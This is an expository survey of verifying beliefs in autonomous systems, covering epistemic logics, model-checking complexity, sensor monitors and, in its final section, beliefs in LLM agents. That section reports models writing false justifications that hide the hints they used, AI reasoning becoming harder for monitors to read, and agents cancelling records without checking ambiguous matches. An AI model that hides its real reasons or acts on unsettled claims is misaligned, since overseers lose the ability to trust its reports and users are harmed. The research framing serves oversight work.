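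Beliefs change through the learning operator, L. The program L(γ) runs γ in each of the pilot's possible worlds and makes every outcome a possible world, while the real world stays unchanged. A test inside L removes the worlds in which it fails. For example, L(?high) leaves only the worlds in which the aircraft is high.

The position of L matters when there is a choice. After L(?high) ∪ L(?low), the pilot has learned either that the aircraft is high or that it is low. After L(?high ∪ ?low), the pilot has learned only that it is one or the other, and both kinds of world remain possible. Some of the usual proof rules for choices are therefore invalid inside L, so Martins and colleagues had to devise new ones.

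### The altimeter

In their main example, a pilot reads an altimeter whose error is at most ε, then decides to climb or descend. Altitude is in thousands of feet, and the aircraft climbs or descends by one unit per second. The pilot decides again within T seconds. The observation is

L(altₐ := *; ?(altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε²)

The first step discards what the pilot believed about the altitude before. The second keeps only the values within ε of the real altitude.

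This symmetric bound avoids two problems with one-sided bounds. An early example in the paper uses alt − altₐ < ε, where the sign appears to be reversed. It limits how far the altimeter can read too low, but the dangerous error is to read too high. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic (d4L) for Belief-Aware Cyber Physical Systems*, a slide deck by the same authors, has altₐ − alt < ε, which is the direction the proof needs. The paper's proof uses that bound too, but after altₐ := * the bound allows possible worlds with arbitrarily low perceived altitudes. By the definitions, the pilot would then never believe the aircraft was high enough and would never descend.

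The controller is

(?B(altₐ − T − ε > 0); v := −1) ∪ (?P(altₐ − T − ε ≤ 0); v := 1)

where v is the vertical speed and Pφ means that the pilot considers φ possible. The pilot descends only if certain that the perceived altitude exceeds T, the greatest distance the aircraft can fall before the next decision, by more than the sensor error. If it might not, the pilot climbs. The motion is

t := 0; t′ = 1, alt′ = v & t < T

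where t is a clock. The safety formula combines the three programs:

(alt > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ ε > 0) → [(observation; controller; motion)*] alt > 0

In words, an aircraft that starts above the ground is still above it after any number of rounds. The proof shows that one round preserves this:

1. Assume that alt > 0 at the start of the round.
2. After the observation, the pilot believes that the perceived altitude is within ε of the real one: B((altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε²).
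3. If the pilot climbs, the altitude only increases, so it stays above 0.
4. If the pilot descends, the controller's test has succeeded, so B(altₐ > T + ε).
5. By step 2, the pilot also believes that the real altitude is at least altₐ − ε. Together with step 4, this gives B(alt > T).
6. The real altitude is the same in every possible world, so B(alt > T) is true only if alt > T.
7. The aircraft descends at speed 1 for less than T seconds, so it falls by less than T and stays above 0.

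In step 6, the proof moves from a claim about belief to a claim about fact, which is possible because the formula in step 5 no longer contains the perceived altitude. The rest of the proof is ordinary reasoning about motion.

The controller is more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose T is 1 and ε is 0.1, so that the aircraft can fall 1,000 feet before the next decision and the altimeter can be wrong by 100 feet. At a real altitude of 1,150 feet, the altimeter might read 1,120. With that reading, the real altitude must be at least 1,020 feet, which is enough for a safe descent. In the model, however, the pilot considers every reading between 1,050 and 1,250 feet possible, and some of these are too low to ensure a safe descent, so the pilot descends only above T + 2ε, or 1,200 feet.

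Martins and colleagues concede that this example does not strictly need a belief operator, since one can treat the reading as an ordinary variable with an unpredictable error and test it directly. They keep beliefs for two reasons. First, the simpler method works for properties that must hold in every run, but not for those that need only one successful run, because a single lucky reading would satisfy them. Second, the designer must work out the worst or best possible error by hand. For example, if a gentle descent is allowed when the aircraft might be high enough, the designer has to change the −ε in the test to +ε, and the resulting formula no longer makes the reason clear.

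Unlike the BDI results, this theorem covers the aircraft as well as the pilot's choices. But it depends on the altimeter's error never exceeding ε, a bound that holds in every run of the model. Martins and colleagues motivate their work with three crashes, including Air France flight 447, in which sensor failures gave the pilots false beliefs and a total of 574 people died. The model doesn't include altimeter failure, so the theorem gives no guarantee if the altimeter fails. They suggest that when beliefs may no longer match reality, safety may have to depend on very conservative actions, such as flying straight and level.

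## Why specifications about beliefs are hard to verify

Specifications about beliefs are hard to verify for four reasons. First, the system's beliefs may not match the world. The altimeter theorem, for example, assumes a bound on error that a real altimeter may exceed. Second, there can be too many possible beliefs to search. Third, when probabilities are involved, there may be no algorithm that can answer a question about even a small program. Fourth, the specification itself can require the wrong beliefs or allow the wrong evidence.

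### The number of possible beliefs

Suppose a model of the highway contains 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the left lane is clear and whether the radar works. It has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states, which a model checker can search. By the possible-worlds definition, car A's beliefs depend on which of these states it has ruled out. Each state can be ruled out or not, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible sets of beliefs, a number with 315,653 digits.

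A car will hold at most a tiny fraction of these beliefs, but the checker has to determine which ones. BDI programs reduce the number of possible beliefs by storing them in a list. If the list can contain each of the 20 facts, its negation or neither, there are 3²⁰ possible lists, about 3.5 billion. However, such a list cannot represent every belief. For example, a car that knows that either its radar or its lidar is faulty, but not which, has ruled out some states without settling either fact.

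Another remedy is to store sets of states more compactly. In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden use binary decision diagrams, which represent a set as a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The left lane is clear in 524,288 of the model's states, but the diagram for that set needs only one question, whether the left lane is clear. Sets with no simple pattern can still need very large diagrams.

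### Several agents and named evidence

Computer scientists compare problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. Five grades matter here:

- NP-complete: a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.
- PSPACE-complete: the memory needed grows only moderately, but every known algorithm can take exponential time.
- EXPTIME-complete: exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case.
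- Nonelementary: the time outgrows 2ⁿ, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, and every other tower of powers of fixed height.
- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

To check whether a specification contradicts itself, an engineer has to solve a satisfiability problem, which means determining whether any model makes a formula true. *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019) lists the complexity of this problem for the logics S5 and KD45. It is NP-complete with one agent and PSPACE-complete with two or more, rising to EXPTIME-complete if formulas can also include common knowledge, which means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

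The first jump in difficulty comes from beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Under axioms 4 and 5, any formula about A's beliefs about its own beliefs is equivalent to one without such nesting, but no similar reduction exists for formulas about what A believes B believes about A.

Satisfiability can be easier to decide when formulas name the evidence for beliefs. According to *NEXP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic* (2015), satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for several one-agent logics that lack axiom 5, but for their counterparts in justification logic it is in a class between NP and PSPACE. Naming the evidence doesn't help with one-agent KD45, where satisfiability is already no harder than in ordinary propositional logic. The advantage can also disappear with several agents. The paper proves that satisfiability for one multi-agent justification logic is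 NEXP-complete, which means roughly that even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

### Memory and common knowledge

The difficulty of model checking a given model depends on how much the agents remember. Suppose B drives up beside A and enters A's blind spot, so A's sensors no longer detect B. If A's local state contains only its current readings, A does not know that B is there. If it contains everything A has observed, which logicians call perfect recall, A does know, as long as B could not have left the blind spot unseen.

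*Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* (Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden) compares three kinds of local state for formulas that combine knowledge with linear temporal logic. The results for several agents with perfect recall come from van der Meyden and Shilov.

| Local state | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
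| Current observation and the time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| All observations so far | PSPACE-complete | decidable but nonelementary | undecidable |

Perfect recall makes verification harder because the history an agent remembers keeps growing. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* shows that such an agent generally needs an unlimited number of local states. If there is only one agent, the checker can replace the history with the set of states the agent still considers possible, and there are finitely many such sets. With two agents, the checker must also track what one agent considers possible about what the other considers possible.

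In van der Meyden and Shilov's algorithm, each further level of nested knowledge makes the complexity exponential in what it was before. Ignoring constants, the complexity for a model of size 10 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with one level and 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number, with two. Common knowledge has unlimited levels, and including it makes the verification problem undecidable.

The same pattern appears in related logics. Shilov, Garanina and Choe report that model checking with perfect recall is also decidable but nonelementary in a branching-time logic, which can express that something happens in some possible future. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), which deals with what agents know about one another's strategies, proves that model checking is decidable without common knowledge and leaves the case with common knowledge open.

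Even the PSPACE entries can be harder to check than linear temporal logic without knowledge, which is also PSPACE-complete. Without knowledge, the time needed to check a fixed formula grows linearly with the size of the model, which suits engineers because they usually check short formulas on large models. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that this advantage can disappear once a formula mentions knowledge. With one agent and perfect recall, the problem is PSPACE-hard in the size of the model even for some fixed formula.

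### What MCMAS and MCK handle

MCMAS and MCK are model checkers for knowledge. According to Engelhardt and colleagues, MCMAS supports knowledge based on the current observation, combined with branching time, while MCK supports all three kinds of local state and both linear and branching time. However, existing tools that allow perfect recall severely restrict how a formula can combine knowledge with temporal operators.

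Both tools check knowledge, which is never false. To check belief, an engineer can borrow Halpern's smaller set of situations, here those in which the radar works, and write "A believes φ" as

K(radar works → φ) ∧ ¬K¬(radar works)

If the radar is stuck on "clear" while the lane is occupied, A can satisfy this formula with "left lane clear" as φ, so the checker can find runs in which A acts on a false belief. Without the formula's second half, a car that knew its radar was broken would believe everything.

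Perfect recall is harder to give up, because whether an action was justified often depends on the past, as it did in the Tempe crash. The best workaround is to decide in advance which parts of the past matter and store them in the current state. For the lane change, it may be enough to store a counter for seconds of clean radar readings and a flag for whether a car has entered the blind spot and not come out. The checker can then use the current observation alone, but it cannot detect anything that follows only from a part of the past that was not stored.

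Restricting communication also helps. Engelhardt and colleagues show that if agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once, the problem is in PSPACE even with perfect recall and common knowledge. This might cover cars that share information only over a perfectly reliable radio channel, but probably not cars that also watch one another.

### Searching for a forbidden belief

A safety check looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a forbidden state. If that state is defined by what agents believe, the check is the plan existence problem of epistemic planning, with the violation as the goal. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parent who wants to collect a birthday parcel and let the other parent know without their daughter finding out.

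The search is finite for one agent that reasons only about facts, though exponentially larger than it would be if the agent could see everything. With two agents, the search can go on forever, which Bolander and colleagues show with a puzzle about two generals. General a has decided to attack at dawn and sends a messenger to tell general b, but the enemy may capture the messenger.

1. At the start there are two possible situations, because b does not know whether a will attack.
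2. The messenger arrives, and b knows the plan. But a does not know that b knows, and the model now needs three situations.
3. The messenger returns safely, and a knows that b knows. But b does not know that the messenger got back, and the model needs four.

Every delivery adds one situation and one level of knowledge, and the plan never becomes common knowledge.

*Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, by Aucher and Bolander, uses such growing models to prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. The proof imitates a simple machine with two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts. The proof represents each number by a chain of possible worlds of that length, and each instruction by an action that changes the chains, so that a plan exists exactly if the machine halts. It needs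 only two agents, and its actions change only beliefs.

For a single agent, the problem is decidable with axiom 5, which reduces nested beliefs about oneself to unnested ones. It is undecidable in S4, a logic of knowledge without that axiom. Stalnaker also drops axiom 5, to keep belief distinct from knowledge, so his solution may make the problem computationally harder.

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), planning is decidable if the conditions under which an action is possible mention only facts, as they do in the puzzle about the generals. It is PSPACE-complete if the actions also change no facts, and NP-complete for some simple kinds of action such as announcements. But limiting the conditions to facts would prevent designers from using rules such as "A may move over only if it believes that B has noticed its indicator", which a specification about beliefs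 is likely to contain.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* restricts the agents' knowledge instead, by adding an axiom called commutativity. Under this axiom, if A knows that B knows φ, then B knows that A knows φ. This is plausible for people talking face to face but often fails on a road, where A's rear camera may show that B's driver has seen the obstacle without B's driver knowing that A can tell.

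These problems do not prevent engineers from verifying the lane-change formula. It concerns one car and does not nest beliefs, so an engineer can stay within the decidable cases. Verification becomes difficult when a specification covers what cars believe about each other.

### The error rate of a belief

Suppose a model checker has proved that A moves left only if it believes the left lane is clear. If A moves left when that belief is false, it enters an occupied lane. The proof does not limit the proportion of A's lane changes in which this happens, which could be one in a million or one in two.

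The direct way to bound ε is to test. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of seeing no error in n independent lane changes is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below one in a million therefore takes about three million lane changes without an error. The result applies only to the roads, weather, sensors and software used in the test, so testing has to start again when the perception software changes.

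Another approach is to estimate the error while the car is driving. Saad Saoud and Ayyash (2026), in *Integrity-Gated Eco-CACC*, do this for a connected electric car that plans its speed so as to reach a traffic light on green. The plan saves energy, but it relies on the car's beliefs about its own position and the timing of the light. A monitor compares the believed position with satellite positioning and lidar. It adds a penalty if the signal timing or another vehicle contradicts the plan. The result, after smoothing, is a residual r in metres, which the monitor converts into a trust score:

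τ = exp(−r / 15)

If τ falls below 0.45, which happens when r exceeds about 12 metres, the car abandons the energy-saving plan and brakes.

Saad Saoud and Ayyash prove that following the plan is safe as long as

believed distance to the stopping point ≥ stopping distance + r

If the car is at most r metres further forward than it believes, it still has room to stop. But the proof assumes that the residual r is never smaller than the car's true error, which is the bound on perception that a designer would want to establish. If the satellite signal, the lidar and the car's own estimate are all wrong by the same 50 metres, they agree with each other, so r is 0 and the trust score is 1.

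The fixed threshold of 0.45 is too low near the stop line. Saad Saoud and Ayyash say that a constant threshold is sufficient if it is at least as high as the score their inequality requires in every reachable state. At the planned speed of 8.8 metres per second, braking takes about 15.6 metres, even without a reaction delay. If the car believes it is 20 metres from the stop line, it has about 4.4 metres to spare, and the inequality requires a score of about 0.74. A score of 0.5 is above the fixed threshold, so the car would keep following the plan although the theorem no longer covers it.

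The simulations covered seven scenarios. In normal driving, and with noisy or missing satellite positioning, the car kept control and drove through the junction. With wrong signal timing, a braking car ahead, a priority vehicle or conflicting sensors, it stopped between 15 and 50 metres before the line. The simulations tested the logic of the switch but did not model sensors realistically. They show that the car brakes when the residual is large, but they do not show that the residual is large whenever the car is badly wrong.

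### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof, as in the cruise-control example with the two pedals. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) apply the same method to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. They suggest also using the monitor during testing, so that developers know to correct their model when an assumption fails.

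Monitoring works well for an assumption such as "the driver never presses both pedals at once", because a violation appears in the inputs. It works less well for an assumption such as "whenever the sensor reads 'safe', the situation is safe". If the monitor receives only the same inputs as the agent, it can't detect when a sensor stuck on "safe" violates this assumption, because the inputs are still consistent with it.

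If a true belief and a false one can occur with exactly the same information available to a monitor, the monitor must respond to both in the same way. It either misses the false belief or raises an alarm about the true one. A more sophisticated monitor cannot avoid this limit entirely. To catch more errors, a designer has to give the monitor more information, for example from a sensor that works on a different physical principle and has its own power supply.

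The best way to handle the possibility of false beliefs is therefore to combine a proof about the system's choices with an error rate measured by testing, a monitor that uses an independent source, and a fallback that relies on as few beliefs as possible. This still assumes that no common cause makes the sources wrong together. Fog, a bad map shared by several components, or a software update can do this, and testing each sensor separately will not reveal the problem.

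### Programs that act on degrees of belief

Tested error rates bring probabilities into the specification, which create a separate difficulty. *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) studies programs whose tests all concern the program's own beliefs, including its degrees of belief.

In one example, a robot looks for coffee along a line. It believes it is at position 0 and that the coffee is at position 2. It can move east, which takes it one or two positions with equal probability, but it cannot tell how far it moved. It can also use a perfectly accurate sensor to check whether the coffee is at its current position. As long as the robot is not certain that it is at position 2, the program lets it either move east or use the sensor.

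After one move, the robot gives positions 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. If the sensor then finds coffee, the robot is certain that it is at 2, and otherwise that it is at 1.

One can now check whether, with probability at least 0.5, the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. The 0.5 is the probability of this happening in the world, and the certainty is part of the robot's belief. The program fails because the property must hold however the robot chooses between its two actions, and a robot that only uses its sensor never moves.

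Moving and then sensing succeeds with probability 0.5, but only if the robot really starts at 0. The model allows it to start further west. From −1, a move takes it to 0 or 1, and the sensor finds no coffee in either place. The robot then becomes certain that it is at 1, although it may be at 0.

### Where verification becomes undecidable

For such programs, even a simple safety property can be undecidable. Liu and Lakemeyer prove this with probabilistic automata, machines with finitely many states that read letters and change state at random, with fixed probabilities for each letter. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and threshold ξ, whether some string of letters takes the automaton to an accepting state with probability at least ξ. The proof turns the automaton into a belief program:

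1. One variable records the automaton's state.
2. Each letter becomes an action whose outcome the program cannot observe.
3. After any string of actions, the program's degree of belief that the variable has an accepting value equals the automaton's probability of being in an accepting state.
4. So this degree of belief always stays below ξ exactly if no string reaches ξ.

An algorithm that could verify step 4 for every program would also decide the question about automata, so no such algorithm exists. The requirement that A's degree of belief in an imminent collision always stay below 0.01 has the same form.

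Verification is hard even though the variable has only finitely many values, because a degree of belief about it can take infinitely many values and "always" puts no limit on how long that degree of belief can keep changing.

Simplifying the actions does not help much:

| Probability of each outcome | Effect of each outcome | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| may depend on the state | does not depend on the state | undecidable |
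| does not depend on the state | may depend on the state | undecidable |
| does not depend on the state | does not depend on the state | open |

The middle case allows no sensors, because a useful sensor's readings must depend on the state. Its proof needs only one random action, equivalent to a fair coin toss. Liu and Lakemeyer conjecture that programs in the open case cannot imitate every probabilistic automaton.

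van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, find similar limits for knowledge. If agents have perfect recall, model checking becomes undecidable once temporal operators can reach any distance into the future. If agents have only their current observation and a clock, it becomes undecidable once formulas can multiply probabilities together, as a statement that two sensors fail independently has to do.

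### A time limit

The best way to address this is to limit how many steps ahead a property covers. Liu and Lakemeyer prove that verification is decidable for any actions their framework allows, if the property covers only a fixed number of steps and does not nest one statement about the program's probabilities inside another.

Their method first groups the infinitely many places where the robot might really start. Within two steps, these places fall into three classes: 0, −1 and everything further west. The method then builds a finite model for each class, which existing probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can check.

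A lane change takes only a few seconds, so its specification can have a time limit, such as requiring that A's degree of belief in a collision stay below 0.01 for the next 50 steps. Properties with a time limit are decidable, but checking them can be impractical. The coffee robot has four possible events at each step, two moves and two sensor readings, so there are up to 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of 50 events. In *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*, Liu, Huang and colleagues offer an algorithm that groups cases by formulas instead of listing them. For properties without a time limit, no algorithm can settle every case.

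Liu and Lakemeyer's framework allows each action only finitely many possible outcomes, so an engineer who describes radar errors with a bell curve must first divide the curve into steps. Without this limit, the framework would need infinite sums, and an algorithm for deciding whether statements about those sums are true would also settle a question about the exponential function that had been open for decades. The altimeter proof handles real numbers by using a fixed maximum error instead of probabilities, which is the better choice when a sensor has a dependable maximum error.

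The framework also requires the robot's model of its actions and sensors to match the real ones. If it doesn't, a sensor may give a reading that the robot considers impossible, and the robot's beliefs become inconsistent. The framework therefore doesn't cover a radar that can stick on "clear" unless A's model includes that fault.

### Deciding which evidence is enough

A completed proof does not show whether the specification was right. Engineers check this through validation. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) uses a logic of knowledge to define verification as building knowledge about whether a system fulfils its requirements, and validation as building knowledge about whether fulfilling them meets the needs of the people concerned.

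Evidence that is sufficient for one design may not be sufficient for another. Suppose a specification requires three seconds of clean radar readings before a lane change, and the engineers chose three seconds because their radar gives 20 readings a second. A later model has a cheaper radar that gives only five readings a second. The car still satisfies the specification, but with 15 readings instead of 60. The specification doesn't show that the reason for choosing three seconds no longer holds, so someone has to record that reason and review it when the radar changes.

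Who decides is partly a moral question. Suppose a collision is C times as bad as waiting for the next gap, and A's degree of belief that the lane is clear is p. On average, moving does less harm than waiting if

(1 − p) × C < 1

p has to exceed 0.9999 if C is 10,000, but only 0.99 if C is 100. A manufacturer that chooses the threshold is therefore choosing how much risk to other people is acceptable to save its customers time. Kannan and Salado count everyone whom a system affects as a stakeholder, which would include the driver of car B, but their logic does not specify how to combine the stakeholders' views. That decision seems to belong with a regulator, or at least in a published standard that people outside the company can contest.

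### Finding errors in a specification

Software can easily detect some errors in a specification. A satisfiability checker can find contradictions, and the satisfiability problem for one agent's beliefs is only NP-complete. If car A never moves left, it satisfies the lane-change formula without any evidence, and a model checker can detect this.

Engineers can find subtler errors by collecting cases on which people agree and comparing those people's judgments with the formula's results. In each case below, a car moves left. The first formula requires the car to believe that the lane is clear, the second requires it to know this, and the third requires it to have a belief that approved sources support. In the last case, the car has made every check it could.

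| Case | Agreed verdict | Belief | Knowledge | Approved sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working radar shows a clear lane. | allow | allows | forbids, if the radar could be faulty without any sign | allows |
| Mud covers the sensors, and the software treats a missing reading as an empty lane. | forbid | allows | forbids | forbids |
| The car has only an old traffic map. | forbid | allows | forbids | forbids |
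| The radar has a fault that no test reveals. | allow | allows | forbids | allows |

The third formula classifies every case correctly, but its designers had these cases in mind. A car that has a working radar but relies on the old map can still satisfy the formula. People can supply only the cases they think of, so some should come from people who did not write the formula.

Records from the road provide another test. Suppose the evidence standard is meant to let A move into an occupied lane at most once in 10,000 lane changes. A million lane changes should then include about 100 such errors or fewer. If there are 500, either the standard is too weak or a sensor is worse than the designers assumed. A standard that is too strict is harder to notice, because it makes cars wait unnecessarily and nobody investigates those waits.

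Accident reports can supply test cases that nobody would have invented. For example, engineers can test a proposed condition on defeat against the log of the Tempe crash to see whether the condition lets a car ignore evidence that its software has set aside.

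## Systems whose beliefs are not written down

An investigator can check whether a BDI program believed that the left lane was clear by looking for that sentence in its list of beliefs. A neural network has no such list. It has millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted in training, and when it runs it computes more numbers, called activations, from its input. If car A is an end-to-end system, B(left lane clear) has no definite truth value until someone decides which patterns of activations count as that belief.

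Language models raise the same problem. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that such a model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A language-model agent is a program that also lets the model call tools, such as a search, and adds their results to the text that the model continues.

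In an example from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search returns one reservation, together with a field that gives the number of matches as two. If the agent cancels the reservation it can see, it may cancel another Sophia Silva's flight. A specification for this agent could require

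□(agent cancels → B(only one reservation matches))

but it is unclear what would make the part after the arrow true.

A language-model agent's text is a better record of its evidence than of its beliefs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) points out that some of these agents keep their picture of the world as text, which could be mapped onto the belief base of a BDI agent. However, the text also contains the user's claims, instructions and the model's own drafts, and the model may act against any of it. When an agent cancels after a count of two, its text contains the evidence, "total_matches: 2", but the agent may also believe things it learned in training that appear nowhere in the text.

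Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers of such agents are dropping concepts like belief. Work on specifications has largely dropped them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines a safety property as a temporal formula about the agent's actions and the states in which it takes them, with no operator for belief. A belief operator for these agents would have to be based on something other than a written list of beliefs. The candidates are the model's internal states, its stated reasons, and what its evidence entails.

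### Probes and what they have to find

To find out which of two things a person thinks more likely, one can offer a dollar if the chosen one is true and see which they choose. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this doesn't work on a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read every activation in a model, change it, and restart the model from exactly the same state. (They wrote when models mostly produced text. Agents that use tools provide more behaviour to go on.)

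A probe is a separate, usually small, model that takes some of these activations and outputs what the language model supposedly believes. The simplest kind looks for a direction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with three neurons. If their average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the network processes text about cats, those numbers define a direction for cats. To find beliefs, a researcher looks for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones.

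Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, most of the beliefs that the probe reads are true.
- Coherence: the beliefs are roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
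- Use: the model uses the representation to work out its output.

A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence includes the consistency that axiom D requires in logics of belief.

Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe has found truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which shows that the probes had not found truth. Burns and colleagues looked for coherence instead, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many other properties are just as coherent as truth, such as being true and easy to verify.

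For judging an action, the most important condition is that the system uses the representation. Suppose that just before an agent cancels a reservation, a probe indicates that only one reservation matches. A researcher can alter the activations until the probe indicates that two match, then let the model continue. If the agent still cancels, whatever the probe was detecting probably wasn't the reason.

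Accuracy fits less well with questions about justification. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring the model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, which would allow for a model that someone had tricked. They chose truth because it is easier to test and better explains the model's success. Researchers must therefore check a probe on settled facts, but an investigator wants to use it on an agent that may have been wrong. Even a perfect probe would supply only Bφ and not the s in s:φ, which is the evidence for the belief.

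Researchers must also decide what to probe. The agent may never have processed the sentence "only one reservation matches". A researcher can restart it from the moment before the cancellation and insert the sentence, but this may make the model work out something it had not worked out when it acted. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested could report the number of matches when asked separately, and that most of those still acted on the visible record in at least a quarter of runs.

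Researchers once hoped to avoid such problems by explaining everything that happens inside a model. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team previously aimed mainly to understand fully how networks work, by splitting them into parts that people can interpret and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

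Partial readings can still be useful. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a tool that translates activations in a model's middle layers into concepts, and find that the new version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. But detecting a concept does not establish what the agent believes. If the tool shows "two" and "reservation" while the agent handles the request for Sophia Silva, the agent may believe that two reservations match, or it may be considering that possibility and about to dismiss it.

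### Reasons that the system states

Reading what the agent writes is much easier. Many language models produce reasoning text before they answer or act, and this text can contain explicit beliefs, such as "only one reservation matches". But it may not include what influenced the action.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention the hint.

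The percentages may understate how faithful the written steps are. As Exame also reports, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

An agent's reasoning text can also mention a fact that did not affect its action. Zhao and colleagues searched the text that agents wrote after seeing a count of two records and before acting on the only one visible. For several agents, 85 to 100 per cent of these texts cited the count. An investigator who read only the text might conclude that the agent had taken the second record into account.

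These tests covered older models, and reasoning text seems to be becoming less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a weakening in several of the properties that let monitors, which usually review an agent's actions and reasoning text, catch misbehavior. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. According to Lindsey, visible reasoning is a less dependable guide than it was partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

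An investigator can compare an agent's stated reasons with other evidence, but stated reasons work badly as part of a specification. A rule that the agent must write "I have checked that only one reservation matches" before it cancels a reservation would be easy to verify, but the agent could satisfy it by writing the sentence without checking anything.

### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues avoid the question of what the agent believes by asking what its observations show. Let S be the set of all possible states of the environment, such as the airline's possible lists of reservations. The agent's evidence σ is the set of states in S that could have produced what the agent has observed. A claim φ is also a set of states, those in which it is true. There are three possibilities:

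- σ ⊆ φ: the claim is true in every state that fits the observations, so the evidence entails it.
- σ ∩ φ = ∅: the claim is false in every such state, so the evidence refutes it.
- Otherwise the claim is open.

Suppose one, two or three reservations could match the name Sophia Silva. If a search that lists every match returns one reservation, it rules out the states with two or three matches and establishes the claim that only one matches. If it returns two, only the states with two matches remain, and the claim is false. A search that always returns just the first match rules out none of these states, so the claim remains open even if only one reservation matches.

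This is the definition of knowledge from interpreted systems, with the agent's observations as its local state. An observer who knows what the tools return can apply it without inspecting the model's internals. Because σ includes everything the agent has observed, the agent cannot benefit from ignoring a result. Uber's software ignored earlier results when it set aside Elaine Herzberg's previous positions.

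The claims that matter come from the user's request. In linguistics, a presupposition is something that a speaker takes for granted. "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. Users can also state a claim outright, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." Zhao and colleagues call an action licensed if each claim behind it is in at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

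- Settled: the evidence entails the claim.
- Resolved: the agent has put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user has decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorised the action as it stands.
- Disclosed: the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In the example, the agent could open the second reservation and ask which Sophia Silva the user means. If cancellations were reversible, it could also cancel one and then mention the other. Zhao and colleagues call an action over-reach if, for at least one claim, it meets none of these conditions.

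The knowledge of preconditions principle would require the agent to know that it has the right reservation. The look-or-ask standard is more permissive because it lets a user settle a claim, and the user can be mistaken. It is stricter than a rule based on probability, because when a search returns only the first match, the agent must ask every time, no matter how rarely two passengers share a name. Other policies weigh the value of a question against the trouble it causes, a calculation that Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out.

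The definition works best when tools report accurately. A search that sometimes misses a record without any sign can never settle the claim, just as a radar that can fail undetected can never give car A knowledge.

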